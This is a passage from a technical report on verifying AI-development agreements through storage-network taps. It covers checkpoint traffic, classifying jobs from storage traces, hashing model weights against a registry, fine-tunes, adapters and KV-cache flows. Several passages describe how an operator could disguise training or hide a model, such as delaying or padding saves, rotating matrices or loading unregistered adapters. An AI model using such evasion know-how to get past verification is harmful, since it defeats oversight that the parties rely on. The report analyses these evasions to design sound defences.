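| The same plus gradients | 16 | 16 TB | 0.88 trillion |

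*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses 12 bytes per parameter, which gives 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* gives the 8-byte and 16-byte figures for the training state in accelerator memory. The 16-byte figure includes gradients, which a run can recompute and doesn't need to save.

Lockwood assumed 14 bytes per parameter for every run and put the resulting error in model size at about 15% either way. That range covers the 12-byte and 16-byte variants. The error would be much larger for a developer who trains with the compact 8-byte state, because a verifier who assumed 14 bytes would estimate 1 trillion parameters for a model that has 1.75 trillion. Mistaking a weights-only file for a full checkpoint makes the estimate wrong by a factor of seven.

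The verifier can often narrow down the checkpoint format by comparing the sizes of writes and reads. A job that tests the model's quality needs to read only the weights, so the same run may produce 14-terabyte writes and 2-terabyte reads. This 7:1 ratio points to the usual 14 bytes per parameter. A 4:1 ratio would suggest the compact format, provided the weights are still 16-bit. The operator's declaration should also state the format, and the verifier can check that it fits the observed sizes.

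Compression complicates the calculation. *BitSnap* (2025) puts an ordinary checkpoint of a 175-billion-parameter model at 2.3 terabytes and describes software that shrinks checkpoints by leaving out some values and storing others less precisely. The reduction depends on the file's contents, so successive saves may also vary more in size.

Even a correct estimate gives only the total number of parameters. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use a small part of their parameters for each token. Two models with checkpoints of the same size can therefore need very different amounts of computation to train. A treaty that limits computation would therefore need other evidence as well.

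### Intervals and write speeds

At 14 bytes per parameter, a model of one trillion parameters writes 14 terabytes per save. If it saves to shared storage every 30 minutes, the average over the whole run is

14 terabytes ÷ 1,800 seconds = 7.8 gigabytes per second.

A 90-day run produces 4,320 such saves, or about 60,000 terabytes. An operator who had to keep all of them for later checks would need about 2,160 disks of 28 terabytes. At the €500 per disk that Cankaya and colleagues assume, the disks would cost about €1.1 million, not counting spare copies. By comparison, 32,000 accelerators cost around $1.5 billion at the $12 million per unit used for the tap estimates.

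How often developers save checkpoints depends on how often the hardware fails. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models is still the usual source for failure rates. MLCommons uses its figure of 419 failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, or nearly eight a day. By a common rule of thumb, developers should lose no more than 5% of the work done since the previous failure, which means saving about 20 times between failures. That is a save every 9.3 minutes for the Llama 3 cluster, and it would be every 1.5 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

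The 40-minute interval that Lockwood observed is much longer. Lockwood attributes this to developers saving often to drives inside the servers and copying only some of those checkpoints to shared storage. The local copies survive most failures, because a failure rarely takes out a whole server (about 5% of the time in the Llama 3 run). *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with a system that keeps small records of recent changes in the memory of the same server and its neighbours, and sends only occasional full checkpoints to remote storage. The AI company Zyphra, in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), reports keeping several recent checkpoints in server memory, where a restarted job can load them almost instantly.

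Taps on the storage fabric would miss the local saves and many of the restarts. A verifier should therefore expect checkpoint writes to appear tens of minutes or more apart, and cannot conclude from a lack of large reads that nothing crashed. An operator hiding a training run could use the same techniques to send far less to shared storage.

Write speeds vary even more than intervals. In an analysis of earlier jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues found that saving a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 GPUs took 200 seconds on average. Writes are much faster in benchmarks. On the US supercomputer Aurora, storage running at nearly 1 terabyte per second can save Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model in under 10 seconds, according to ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports that the storage company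 Everpure had the fastest result in the September 2026 round of MLPerf, writing the checkpoint of a 1.25-trillion-parameter model in 17.74 seconds.

| Case | Size of one save | Time to write | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters, in production (Wan and colleagues) | about 2.5 TB at 14 bytes | 200 seconds | 12 GB/s |
| 800 billion, in production (Lockwood) | about 11 TB at 14 bytes | 3.6 minutes | 52 GB/s |
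| 405 billion, benchmark (ALCF) | 5.3 TB | under 10 seconds | nearly 1,000 GB/s |
| 1.25 trillion, benchmark (StorageReview) | 16.7 TB | 17.7 seconds | 942 GB/s |

The production figures are the better guide to what taps will record. Across all 40 of Lockwood's runs, checkpoints reached shared storage at 50 to 200 gigabytes per second, with no clear link to model size. Nearly every run spent less than 10% of its time on these transfers. Because the accelerators keep working while each checkpoint transfers to storage, the operator gains little from speeding up the transfer.

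Larger models will probably save less often for the same reason. A 10-trillion-parameter model would write 140 terabytes per save, which takes nearly 12 minutes at 200 gigabytes per second. To keep saving under 10% of the run time, the operator would have to wait about two hours between saves or buy faster storage.

These speeds also weaken the *System overview*'s case for sampling checkpoint traffic instead of hashing all of it. The tap equipment costed earlier can hash 3 terabits (375 gigabytes) per second for each unit of 256 accelerators. That is more than the entire cluster sent to storage in any of Lockwood's runs. Everpure's record benchmark simulated 1,024 accelerators, or four units, so it comes to about 235 gigabytes per second per unit. On this evidence, checkpoints are a poor reason to give up complete hashing, though a site that sends all its traffic out through a few servers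 would need its own calculation.

### Reading the training data

A training run also has to read its data, and nacicankaya says storage taps can reveal which datasets servers read. For a language model, the volume is small. Lucid Computing's reference frontier run uses 40 trillion tokens over three months, at about 4 bytes of text per token. That is 160 terabytes, or about 20 megabytes per second for the whole cluster over 90 days. The checkpoint writes of the trillion-parameter model average nearly 400 times as much.

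Even this small amount of traffic may be absent, because the operator can copy the data to drives inside the servers before training starts. Split between 4,000 servers, 160 terabytes is only 40 gigabytes each. Zheng (2025), in *Running LLM Checkpointing Benchmark using DLIO*, likewise describes reading the dataset as the lighter part of a language model's storage work, with checkpoints running to terabytes.

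Training on images can produce more read traffic than checkpoint traffic. Wilson and De Salvador list 77 megabytes per second as the reading speed needed to keep one recent Nvidia accelerator busy while it trains FLUX, an image generator. That is almost four times the reading speed of the entire text run. A thousand such accelerators would read 77 gigabytes per second, about ten times the average checkpoint traffic in the trillion-parameter example. A verifier who looks only for checkpoints would miss the strongest signal of an image or video model in training.

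The content of text reads is more useful evidence than their volume. Servers that only run a finished model have little reason to read terabytes of training text, so if servers declared for inference read data that matches a well-known dataset, that calls for an explanation. Volume alone would be weak evidence, because many services look up documents while they answer users.

### How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the pattern

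Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. If it updates every parameter, each save is as large as in the original training. The run is shorter, though, and Wan and colleagues note that it usually needs fewer GPUs. It starts with a large read, since the servers have to load the existing model. A verifier might see the servers read 2 terabytes of weights and then write a few dozen saves of 14 terabytes each over several days.

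Many developers use a cheaper method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If these amount to 0.5% of a trillion-parameter model, a full checkpoint takes about 70 gigabytes, and the finished additional weights alone take 10 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Checkpoints of that size could be mistaken for those of an ordinary small model. A large write occurs only if the developer merges the additional weights into the original ones at the end and stores the result as one file.

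Morris, Mistreanu and Louie (2026) recorded this sequence on a small scale in *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on a cluster with networked storage. Exporting the merged model produced the highest peak in any of their traces, 5.3 gigabytes per second. Fine-tuning an image generator produced repeated checkpoint bursts of 2 to 3.5 gigabytes per second, with almost no traffic between them. All six test jobs ran on a single consumer GPU and took about two hours in total, so the shape of the traffic is more informative than the numbers.

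Their reinforcement-learning job produced almost no storage traffic. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own scored attempts, so it creates much of its training data as it trains and reads little from storage. But this job trained a small network to play Space Invaders, and a language model has far more state to save. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives its 840-gigabyte checkpoint figure for reinforcement learning on a language model. It also describes a method that saves only the parameters that have changed, at 5 to 20 gigabytes a time, which would make the writes at least 40 times smaller and variable in size.

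The signal from checkpoint writes is clearest for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset, and weaker for later stages. Enforcing a ban on new frontier models mostly requires detecting pre-training. To enforce a ban on improving existing models, the verifier would have to detect LoRA and reinforcement learning, which would mean relying much more on matching hashes of the weights that the servers later load.

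### Ordinary traffic that looks like checkpoints

Some routine work also moves terabytes on a schedule. Backups copy stored files to another system, often every night. Storage systems rebalance, moving data between their own machines, when someone adds a drive or one fails. Programs called scrubbers reread old files in the background to check for damage.

The verifier places the main set of taps at the ports of the accelerator servers. Backups, rebalancing and scrubbing mainly involve the storage machines, so their traffic should not cross those ports. A second set of taps at the storage end would record more of this traffic. Comparing the records from the two sets shows which transfers came from an accelerator server.

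Scientific simulations are harder to rule out because they run on the same kinds of servers as training runs and save their state for the same reason. Tarraf and colleagues write that two common practices, checkpointing and visualisation, make the traffic of supercomputer programs periodic. A weather model that writes its whole state every half hour could produce simultaneous bursts of constant size, as a language model's training run does.

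Reads after a save may help to distinguish training from a simulation. Developers keep testing a language model during training, so other servers load the weights, which are about a seventh the size of a full checkpoint. Simulations have no obvious equivalent. Nobody seems to have tested this method, and it would miss a developer who tests the model on the training servers. A more reliable method is for the operator to declare the simulation and produce the saved files, which must match the recorded hashes.

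Importing new data can also make checkpoint writes harder to recognise. In *PRISM*, Kumar, Prativadi and colleagues (2026) studied 90 days of storage records from three of Meta's research clusters, each with at least 8,000 GPUs. On one storage system, reads dominated most of the time, but in some periods writes nearly matched them. They attribute this to staff bringing in large datasets while other jobs wrote checkpoints. They describe research traffic as irregular and bursty, whereas production training runs on predictable schedules. A verifier will find it easier to pick out a single run that fills a cluster for months than one of many experiments sharing the same storage.

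### Tests of classifying jobs from storage traces

Supercomputer operators have long tried to sort jobs by their storage traffic, mainly to stop jobs from interfering with each other. *Fast and Actionable Classification of HPC I/O Time Series* (Gonthier, Teylo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt, using 819,771 records of reading and writing from two systems. Its method cuts each record into short windows, gives each window a symbol for its shape and level, and groups jobs with similar strings of symbols. For example, it separates jobs that write throughout from those that write only at the end.

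Their records of real traffic were noisy. Of four other kinds of data that researchers use to test such methods, only earthquake recordings were noisier. A standard method sorted the jobs of one system into 11 groups but put 64% of them into two. The new method does better, and a scheduler that uses its groups can cut the slowdown from shared storage by up to 24%. But the groups are not labelled as "training" or "simulation", for example, so the study has no accuracy figure that a verifier could use.

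*IOSage* (2026) tests a classifier built for a different task, finding patterns that slow down a program's storage access. Of the 488 test runs, 330 share a configuration or a job with a run in the classifier's training data and 158 do not. The study scores both groups. A test for verification would need the same split, because an operator can always run a job that the classifier has never seen. *I/O Burst Prediction for HPC Clusters using Darshan Logs* (Saeedizade, Taheri and Arslan, 2023) predicts bursts of traffic across whole supercomputers five minutes ahead, but does not identify the jobs behind them. Its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, is above 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

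None of these studies set out to tell AI training from other work, and none involved an operator trying to deceive the classifier. Two studies of other signals did try to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, did so with 98.2% accuracy from readings such as chip temperature and power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reached 97% from a GPU's power draw alone. Both teams also tried to disguise training.

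Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for storage traffic, and disguise would probably be fairly easy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could defeat many classifiers based on general chip activity, for instance by making training 20% slower so that it resembles inference. Disguising checkpoints should slow training much less, because an operator can delay a save by a random number of minutes or add meaningless data to it while the accelerators keep working. The timing and size of writes are therefore best used to decide which stretches of the record to challenge first, and stretches that look harmless still need occasional random challenges.

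## Identifying a model from its weight loads

Training leaves a weights file on shared storage, and every server that runs the model needs a copy. When servers read the file, the verifier gets another chance to find an undeclared model, including one trained elsewhere. An 800-gigabyte read is easy to notice, but identifying the model takes more evidence.

### How a serving cluster loads a model

An inference service loads its weights when it starts and often again later. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a fast loading system, lists the usual reasons: the operator adds copies of the model when demand rises, replaces a failed server, or brings back a model that it had cleared from idle accelerators. New versions must also be loaded. *RTP-LLM* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's inference system, which serves more than 100 million users and is meant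 to load models of over 600 billion parameters within minutes so that business units can update them continuously.

Suppose a 1-terabyte model runs as 40 replicas, each on 16 accelerators split across two servers. The amount of data that crosses the storage fabric depends on the loading software.

| How the software loads the model | Read from storage | Distinct content |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 640 processes, one per accelerator, reads the whole file | 640 TB | 1 TB |
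| Each server reads the whole file once, and its eight processes share it | 80 TB | 1 TB |
| Each process reads only its own shard | 40 TB | 1 TB |
| One replica reads the file and passes it on to the others | 1 TB | 1 TB |

Operators have good reasons to choose options lower in this table. vLLM's *runai model streamer*, a documentation page for a widely used inference program, explains how to save a model already split into shards so that no worker has to read the entire checkpoint. Google Cloud's *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer* describes another way to avoid duplicate reads, in which each process fetches an equal part of the file and shares it with the others over the fast links between accelerators. For large training runs, *Orbax* (2026) has one replica read the checkpoint and broadcast it to the rest, which divides the storage traffic by the number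 of replicas.

Some loads produce no storage traffic because the server still has the weights cached in its ordinary memory. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) cites a production trace in which only 20 to 46% of one system's loads missed that cache. Zhu and colleagues' system copies a running model directly from one server's accelerators to another's, and fills a group of new replicas within a rack in about a third of a second. Storage taps would record only the first load. The number of reads therefore doesn't reliably indicate the number of replicas unless the operator declares how its software loads models.

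### What sizes and counts reveal

In the 40-terabyte case, the taps record 640 transfers of 62.5 gigabytes each, eight to each of 80 servers. If the verifier knows that a replica takes two servers, it can calculate that each replica holds 1 terabyte of weights. But sizes alone can't show that all 40 replicas hold the same weights. The record would look identical if 39 replicas ran the declared model and one ran a secretly fine-tuned copy.

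The size also doesn't determine the number of parameters, because models store them at different precisions. One terabyte holds 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a trillion at 8 bits, or 2 trillion at 4 bits. Zhu and colleagues report that the checkpoint of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, is 805 gigabytes, or about half a byte per parameter. A 16-bit model with 400 billion parameters is almost the same size.

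Loading time is even less useful for identifying a model. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* reports on a trillion-parameter model of 595 gigabytes, in 87 files, that ran on 16 accelerators. It initially took 76 minutes to load. After engineers spread the files over more storage devices and switched to a loader that makes many large reads at once, the same weights loaded in just over 5 minutes.

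Exact byte counts are more useful than approximate ones. A weights file consists of tensors, which are blocks of numbers such as the matrices in each layer. Its length depends on the number of tensors, their shapes and the precision of the numbers. Two models of different designs will rarely have files of exactly the same length, so an exact count can rule out most entries on a list of declared models.

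File sizes can disprove an operator's declaration of which model it is loading, but they cannot confirm it. They do not distinguish a fine-tune from its parent, and even unrelated models can match. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool for tracing a model's ancestry and tests it against OpenLLaMA, which has the same tensor shapes as Meta's Llama but was trained independently. An operator that wanted to hide a model could deliberately give it the same design as a declared model and split the file into shards of the same sizes.

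### Matching hashes against a registry

To confirm which model the servers loaded, the verifier needs a registry of hashes of the declared weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives examples of rules that would create one. Operators would have to commit to every checkpoint with at least one independent body, during and after training. They could run only approved models, even internally.

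Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, already names its large files by their SHA-256 hashes. NVIDIA used these names to check the files it had spread over different disks in its loading test. Each file's hash still matched its name, because spreading a file over disks doesn't change its bytes.

A tap hashes traffic piece by piece without regard to where files begin, so it does not produce file hashes. At one hash per megabyte, loading the 1-terabyte model produces a million hashes per replica, or 40 million for 40 replicas.

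The 40 sets of hashes match only if the pieces begin at the same points in the data. If one server reads a small configuration file first, every later piece of its stream covers slightly different bytes, and none of its hashes match those of the other servers. The parties could avoid this by tying the pieces to fixed positions in each file. The verifier could then confirm that all 40 replicas loaded the same terabyte and check it against a registry of piece hashes, without asking the operator for any data.

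But fixed positions would also make it easy to look up public files by their hashes, which is the secrecy risk described earlier. nacicankaya leaves hash boundaries as an open question for whoever designs the protocol. The operator loses little secrecy over declared weights, since the verifier already knows which models should be there, but could lose a significant amount over datasets. A simple tap cannot treat weights and datasets differently.

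If the parties reject fixed positions, the matching must happen in the sealed checking cluster. Once the operator's data has reproduced the tap's hashes, the cluster rebuilds the weights file and looks it up in the registry. This reveals less to the verifier, but covers only the loads that the verifier chooses to challenge.

### When the same weights have different bytes

A whole-file hash breaks easily. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, a system for storing large collections of models, point out that such a hash treats the file as indivisible, so changing one byte hides everything that two versions still share. Honest operators change the bytes of their files all the time:

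- **Re-sharding.** An operator that moves a model from 16 accelerators to 8 may cut it into different shards. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that this changes which slice each process holds but leaves the numbers as they were.
- **Repacking.** *ShuntServe* (2026) describes an inference system that stores each shard in its own raw binary format to avoid unnecessary downloads. Zhu and colleagues pack tens of thousands of tensors into one continuous image per accelerator. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, four such images total 868 gigabytes, compared with 805 for the published checkpoint, partly because each accelerator needs its own copy of some weights.
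- **Conversion to another precision.** Inference usually runs on smaller numbers than training. In *Supercharging Olmo-core*, the training checkpoint stores 32-bit weights, and the software makes the 16-bit version after loading. Even the first file that an operator releases may therefore have no bytes in common with the checkpoint it came from.

Hashing each tensor separately handles most changes of layout. The common safetensors format makes this fairly easy. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position, and the raw numbers follow (*CryptoTensors*, 2025). The sealed cluster can read the header, cut out each tensor and hash it, so the hashes don't depend on the order of the tensors or how they are divided into files.

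*Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan et al., 2025) compared hashing units on 1,742 models from Hugging Face, totaling about 20 terabytes. The goal was to save disk space by finding duplicates, and a registry has to do a similar kind of matching.

| Unit hashed | Distinct hashes | Duplicate data found |
|---|---|---|
| File | 5,683 | 3.8% |
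| Layer | 63,878 | 7.5% |
| Tensor | 452,109 | 11.1% |
| Chunk, about 85 kilobytes on average | 221,818,920 | 12.1% |

Hashing whole tensors found nearly as many duplicates as hashing chunks, with about 1/500 as many hashes. The main difference was in the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token. If a developer adds a few tokens, the hash of the whole table changes, but chunks can still match the old rows. At this collection's average tensor size of 42 megabytes, a 1-terabyte model would need about 24,000 hashes, which would take up less than a megabyte.

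If the operator has split individual tensors between accelerators, the cluster has to join the slices before hashing them. It can do this using the position of each slice, which training software such as that in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) already saves.

Tensor hashes still fail when a conversion changes a tensor's contents. For example, the converter for GGUF, a popular format for low-precision models, reorders some rows in the attention matrices of Llama-type models. Bin Adil and Aamir had to reverse this reordering before they could compare a copy with its parent.

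A canonical format would fix the layout, the precision, and the order of rows and tensors in advance. nacicankaya cites internet standards that define canonical forms for XML and JSON, so that equivalent documents have the same bytes and the same digital signature. If operators had to store and load models only in the canonical format, they would lose layouts built for speed. Zhu and colleagues cut one model's loading time on a single server from 20.1 seconds to 0.4, mostly by changing the layout. A milder rule would let operators load any layout that the sealed cluster can convert back to the canonical format before hashing.

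No translation can recover the 16-bit original from a 4-bit copy, because rounding has destroyed information. Instead, the operator can register the original weights, the conversion program and the settings, and the sealed cluster repeats the conversion. If the result matches the file that crossed the cable, the registry gains an entry for the converted copy, and later loads need only a comparison of hashes. Wang and colleagues propose a similar step for saving space as future work, but have not tested it. Many repositories hold several low-precision versions of one model, and a library could keep only the original and the settings, then regenerate a version on request.

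The repeated conversion must produce exactly the same bytes. Simple rounding does, but some methods tune the rounding on sample text, using calculations whose last digits can vary between chips. For those, the operator would also have to declare the sample text and keep the software and the order of the arithmetic the same. Lossless compression is easier to handle because it preserves every bit. The method in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) shrinks a model to about 70% of its size, and the cluster only has to decompress the file before hashing it. If the operator stores files encrypted, as in *CryptoTensors*, the cluster also needs the key.

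A workable registry would probably combine tensor hashes for re-sharded and repacked files with repeated conversions for changes of precision. The cluster has to repeat each conversion only once, regardless of the number of replicas.

### Telling weights from other data

A verifier can use a registry to clear the weights it contains, but may also want to know whether traffic that the operator calls a log backup is really a model. Unencrypted weights have a statistical pattern that can help the verifier tell, and researchers have studied it closely because it makes models compressible.

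Most large models on Hugging Face store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format. One bit gives the sign, eight the exponent and seven the mantissa. The exponent sets a number's size to within a factor of two, and the mantissa gives its value within that range. Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but a model uses few of them, because its weights cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve. In a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 30% of the numbers have a size between 0.5 and 1, 27% between 1 and 2, and 19% between 0.25 and 0.5. Each of these ranges has its own exponent, so three exponents cover 76% of the numbers.

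The exponents in real models' weights are distributed in much the same way. *ZipServ* (2026) measured three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters from different developers. The three most common exponents covered more than 67% of the weights, and the top seven covered more than 95%. The entropy of the exponents, a measure of how much information they carry, was 2.57 to 2.74 bits out of a possible 8. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred. *NeuralZip* (2026) found a slightly wider range of entropies, up to 3.3 bits, and also found that the signs and mantissas looked almost random.

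A test needs very little data, since one megabyte contains 500,000 bfloat16 numbers. Software can count their exponents and signs. Unlike model weights, encrypted or well-compressed data would use all 256 exponents about equally. About half of a model's weights are negative, whereas plain English text would give every number the same sign because the first bit of each character is always zero.

The test has to run where the content is available. The sealed cluster could run it on any data the verifier challenges. A tap could also run it on passing traffic and report a yes or no for each megabyte, which the operator could check as it checks the hashes. The verifier would then find suspicious transfers sooner, but the tap would need extra circuits and would reveal slightly more about the operator's traffic.

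The pattern cannot identify a model. *LCT* (2026) reports that random numbers drawn from a bell curve have an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits, almost the same as trained weights. The pattern comes from the bell-curve shape of the distribution, so a frontier model, a small research model and an untrained network all pass the test.

Data other than model weights can also pass a test for low exponent entropy. *LEXI* (2026) found at most about 3 bits of exponent entropy in a small model's weights, and a similar concentration of exponent values in its activations and caches. In *LCT*, one model's weights had entropies of 2.58 to 2.70 bits, and its activations had entropies of 0.63 to 3.91 bits. KV caches kept on shared storage would therefore trigger many false alarms.

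Low-precision models are a growing problem for the test. The trillion-parameter model in NVIDIA's example stores its weights as 4-bit integers, which have no exponent. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) extends the compression work to 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, but these have fewer exponent bits in which a pattern could appear. Ordinary lossless compression also hides the pattern, because it saves space by removing this skew. The test can support other evidence that a transfer contains weights, but a negative result is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

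### Fine-tunes and merged models

A full fine-tune has the same size and statistics as its parent, but most of its weights differ slightly from the parent's. Lan and colleagues estimate that fine-tunes make up 99.6% of the models on Hugging Face and 99.1% of the storage. Only 25.8% of the 2.75 million repositories they examined in March 2026 had usable information about the base model.

If developers freeze some layers during fine-tuning, the tensor hashes for those layers still match the parent model's. For the other layers, the cluster has to compare the weights themselves. Wang and colleagues compared two models weight by weight and counted how many bits differed per weight. Fine-tunes of the same base differed mainly in the last bits of the mantissa, while unrelated models differed almost everywhere. With a threshold of four differing bits out of 16, this method correctly identified whether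 two models belonged to the same family in 93.5% of cases.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares models using only a sample of their weights. From each large tensor, it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, at positions that depend on the tensor's role, layer and size. These positions are the same in two models of the same design, so the tool can measure how closely their numbers agree. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Combined with other measurements, the method found the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and gave no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The test was small and did not include attempts to deceive the tool.

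The tool has trouble distinguishing a rounded copy from a lightly fine-tuned one, which a verifier needs to do. One fine-tuned model had a similarity score of 0.9998 with its parent, and the tool labelled it a converted copy. At 4 bits, the noise from rounding is about as large as the change from light fine-tuning. So if an operator claims that an unknown file is a low-precision version of a declared model, a high similarity score is not enough to confirm the claim, and the cluster still has to repeat the conversion. Similarity is more useful after a mismatch, when investigators can use it to identify which declared model the unknown one came from.

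An operator can also disguise a model's ancestry by reordering or rotating its matrices in matching ways, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes a number-by-number comparison fail. These changes don't affect some measurements, such as a matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) combines measurements of this kind to distinguish models with independent origins, models from the same series and models with a shared base. Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a new model is trained on another model's outputs, because the two share no weights.

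Parties to an agreement should agree on a test for identifying models before they need it. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a statistic computed for Huawei's Pangu Pro model and for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that Huawei denied copying, the analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it. Outsiders had little basis for interpreting the score until somebody showed that unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

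Merging makes a new model without training by averaging the weights of two or more fine-tunes, often with different proportions in different layers. The result is as large as each parent, but its tensors match none of theirs, and a verifier who looks only for training runs would see nothing unusual. Bin Adil and Aamir's method can often recover the recipe from samples. For Monarch-7B, it estimated proportions of 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1%, close to the published 36, 34 and 30%. The method works only if the true parents are among the candidates. An honest operator can make the check much easier by declaring the parents and the recipe, so that the cluster can repeat the merge exactly. If the merging method discards changes at random, the declaration also has to include the random seed.

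### Adapters and what a declaration has to cover

An adapter is a small set of extra weights, such as the LoRA weights described earlier, that a server loads alongside an unchanged base model. In the collection that Wang and colleagues studied, 388 of the 1,742 repositories contained adapters. These took up 20 gigabytes in total, averaging about 52 megabytes each. An adapter of that size is about 1/20,000 the size of a 1-terabyte base model. It crosses a 200-gigabit port in about 2 milliseconds and adds about 50 hashes to the base model's million.

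Adapters are difficult for a registry to handle because the base model still matches its entry exactly. The verifier may find that all 40 replicas loaded approved weights and still not know what model is running, since an adapter can give the base model a new skill or undo some of its safety training. Two adapters can also combine to produce behaviour that neither produces alone, so a rule may have to list permitted combinations.

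Each way of changing a model therefore needs its own entry in the declaration. The sizes below are for a 1-terabyte base model with 500 billion 16-bit parameters.

| What the servers load | Size | What matches the registry | What the operator has to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-sharded or repacked copy | About 1 TB | Every tensor, once the cluster has restored the layout | How to restore the layout |
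| 4-bit copy | 0.25–0.3 TB | Almost nothing until the cluster repeats the conversion | Original, program, settings and any sample text |
| Full fine-tune | 1 TB | Only tensors that training left unchanged | New entry, with its parent |
| Merged model | 1 TB | Little or nothing until the cluster repeats the merge | Parents, recipe and any random seed |
| Adapter | Megabytes to a few gigabytes | The whole base model, but not the adapter | New entry, and the base models and adapters it may run with |

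It seems better to require a registry entry for every file of weights than to set a minimum size. A minimum would keep the registry short, but any threshold high enough to save much work would exempt most adapters. An entry is only a few hashes, and software can create it automatically whenever a developer saves a version for use. The operator would have to register the hashes before first loading the weights. Otherwise it could run an unregistered model and add the entry only after the verifier challenged that part of the record.

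Registering a model takes much less work than testing it for safety, so the rule must also specify which entries inherit their parent's approval. Re-sharded copies could inherit it automatically because their weights are the same. Low-precision copies behave slightly differently, so the parties might accept only those made with certain conversion programs. Fine-tunes, merged models and adapters would need some separate testing, which would take far more work than hashing at a company like Alibaba that updates its models continuously.

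## What KV-cache transfers reveal

A registry of hashes lets the verifier check which weights the servers loaded, but not what the servers then did with them. KV caches can help show this, because a server produces them as it processes and generates text. When a cache crosses a tapped link, the verifier gets a trace of one particular computation. Many requests never touch shared storage, so these transfers don't measure total use.

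### Why operators move caches

Answering a request takes two steps. In prefill, the accelerators process all the tokens of the prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic circuits busy. In decode, they write the answer one token at a time. They must read the cache from accelerator memory for each new token, so memory speed limits how fast they can write. Many operators now run prefill and decode on separate servers so that a long prompt doesn't delay answers in progress. *ARK* (2026) calls this common practice and cites Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot as an example. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) points out that the prefill server must then send each request's cache to the decode server.

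Operators also move caches to reuse them. A server that still has the keys and values for the earlier text in a conversation needs to process only the new message. This matters most for AI agents, which repeatedly call tools such as a terminal. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports traces in which the average task took 157 turns. The context averaged 32,700 tokens per turn, of which 429 were new, so the cache could supply the keys and values for 98.7% of the context. Thousands of such tasks produce more cache than the servers' memory can hold, so the operator keeps the caches on disks.

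### Which network the caches cross

| Route | Network |
|---|---|
| Shared disks to a server, or back | Storage fabric |
| Prefill server to decode server | Usually the compute fabric |
| Another server's memory or drives | Usually the compute fabric |
| The server's own memory or drives | Neither |
| One data centre to another | Frontend network |

DeepSeek's system, which Wu and colleagues describe, uses the first two routes. Each server has eight ports on the compute fabric and one on the storage fabric. A prefill server reads the old part of the cache from the 3FS file system, processes the new tokens and sends the complete cache over the compute fabric to a decode server. The decode server writes the cache back to shared disks in blocks of 64 tokens as it generates the answer.

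When only prefill servers read KV caches from storage, their storage ports are saturated while those of the decode servers are almost idle. DualPath therefore lets decode servers read caches too and pass them to the prefill servers over the compute fabric. Storage taps record the read either way, but the server that fetched a cache may not be the one that used it, so the verifier can't tell from the addresses alone where the computation took place.

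Other systems keep more of the traffic away from shared storage. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes Kimi's system, which pools the spare memory and drives of the GPU servers. *LMCache* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that can put caches in a server's memory, on its local disk or on remote storage. *SAC* (2026) proposes fetching caches over CXL, a memory-sharing link that would need its own taps.

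The handoff from prefill to decode can also be large. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), Mooncake and DeepSeek send the full cache to a decode server on every turn. Storage taps miss this traffic, and only random sampling is practical on the compute fabric. *Prefill-as-a-Service* considers models whose caches are small enough to send between data centres. Those transfers would cross the frontend taps and could easily exceed the text traffic there.

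### Cache size per token

Each layer of a language model stores its own keys and values for every token. In grouped-query attention, a common design, several of the layer's attention heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. The cache for one token takes up

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each contains. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit numbers, that gives

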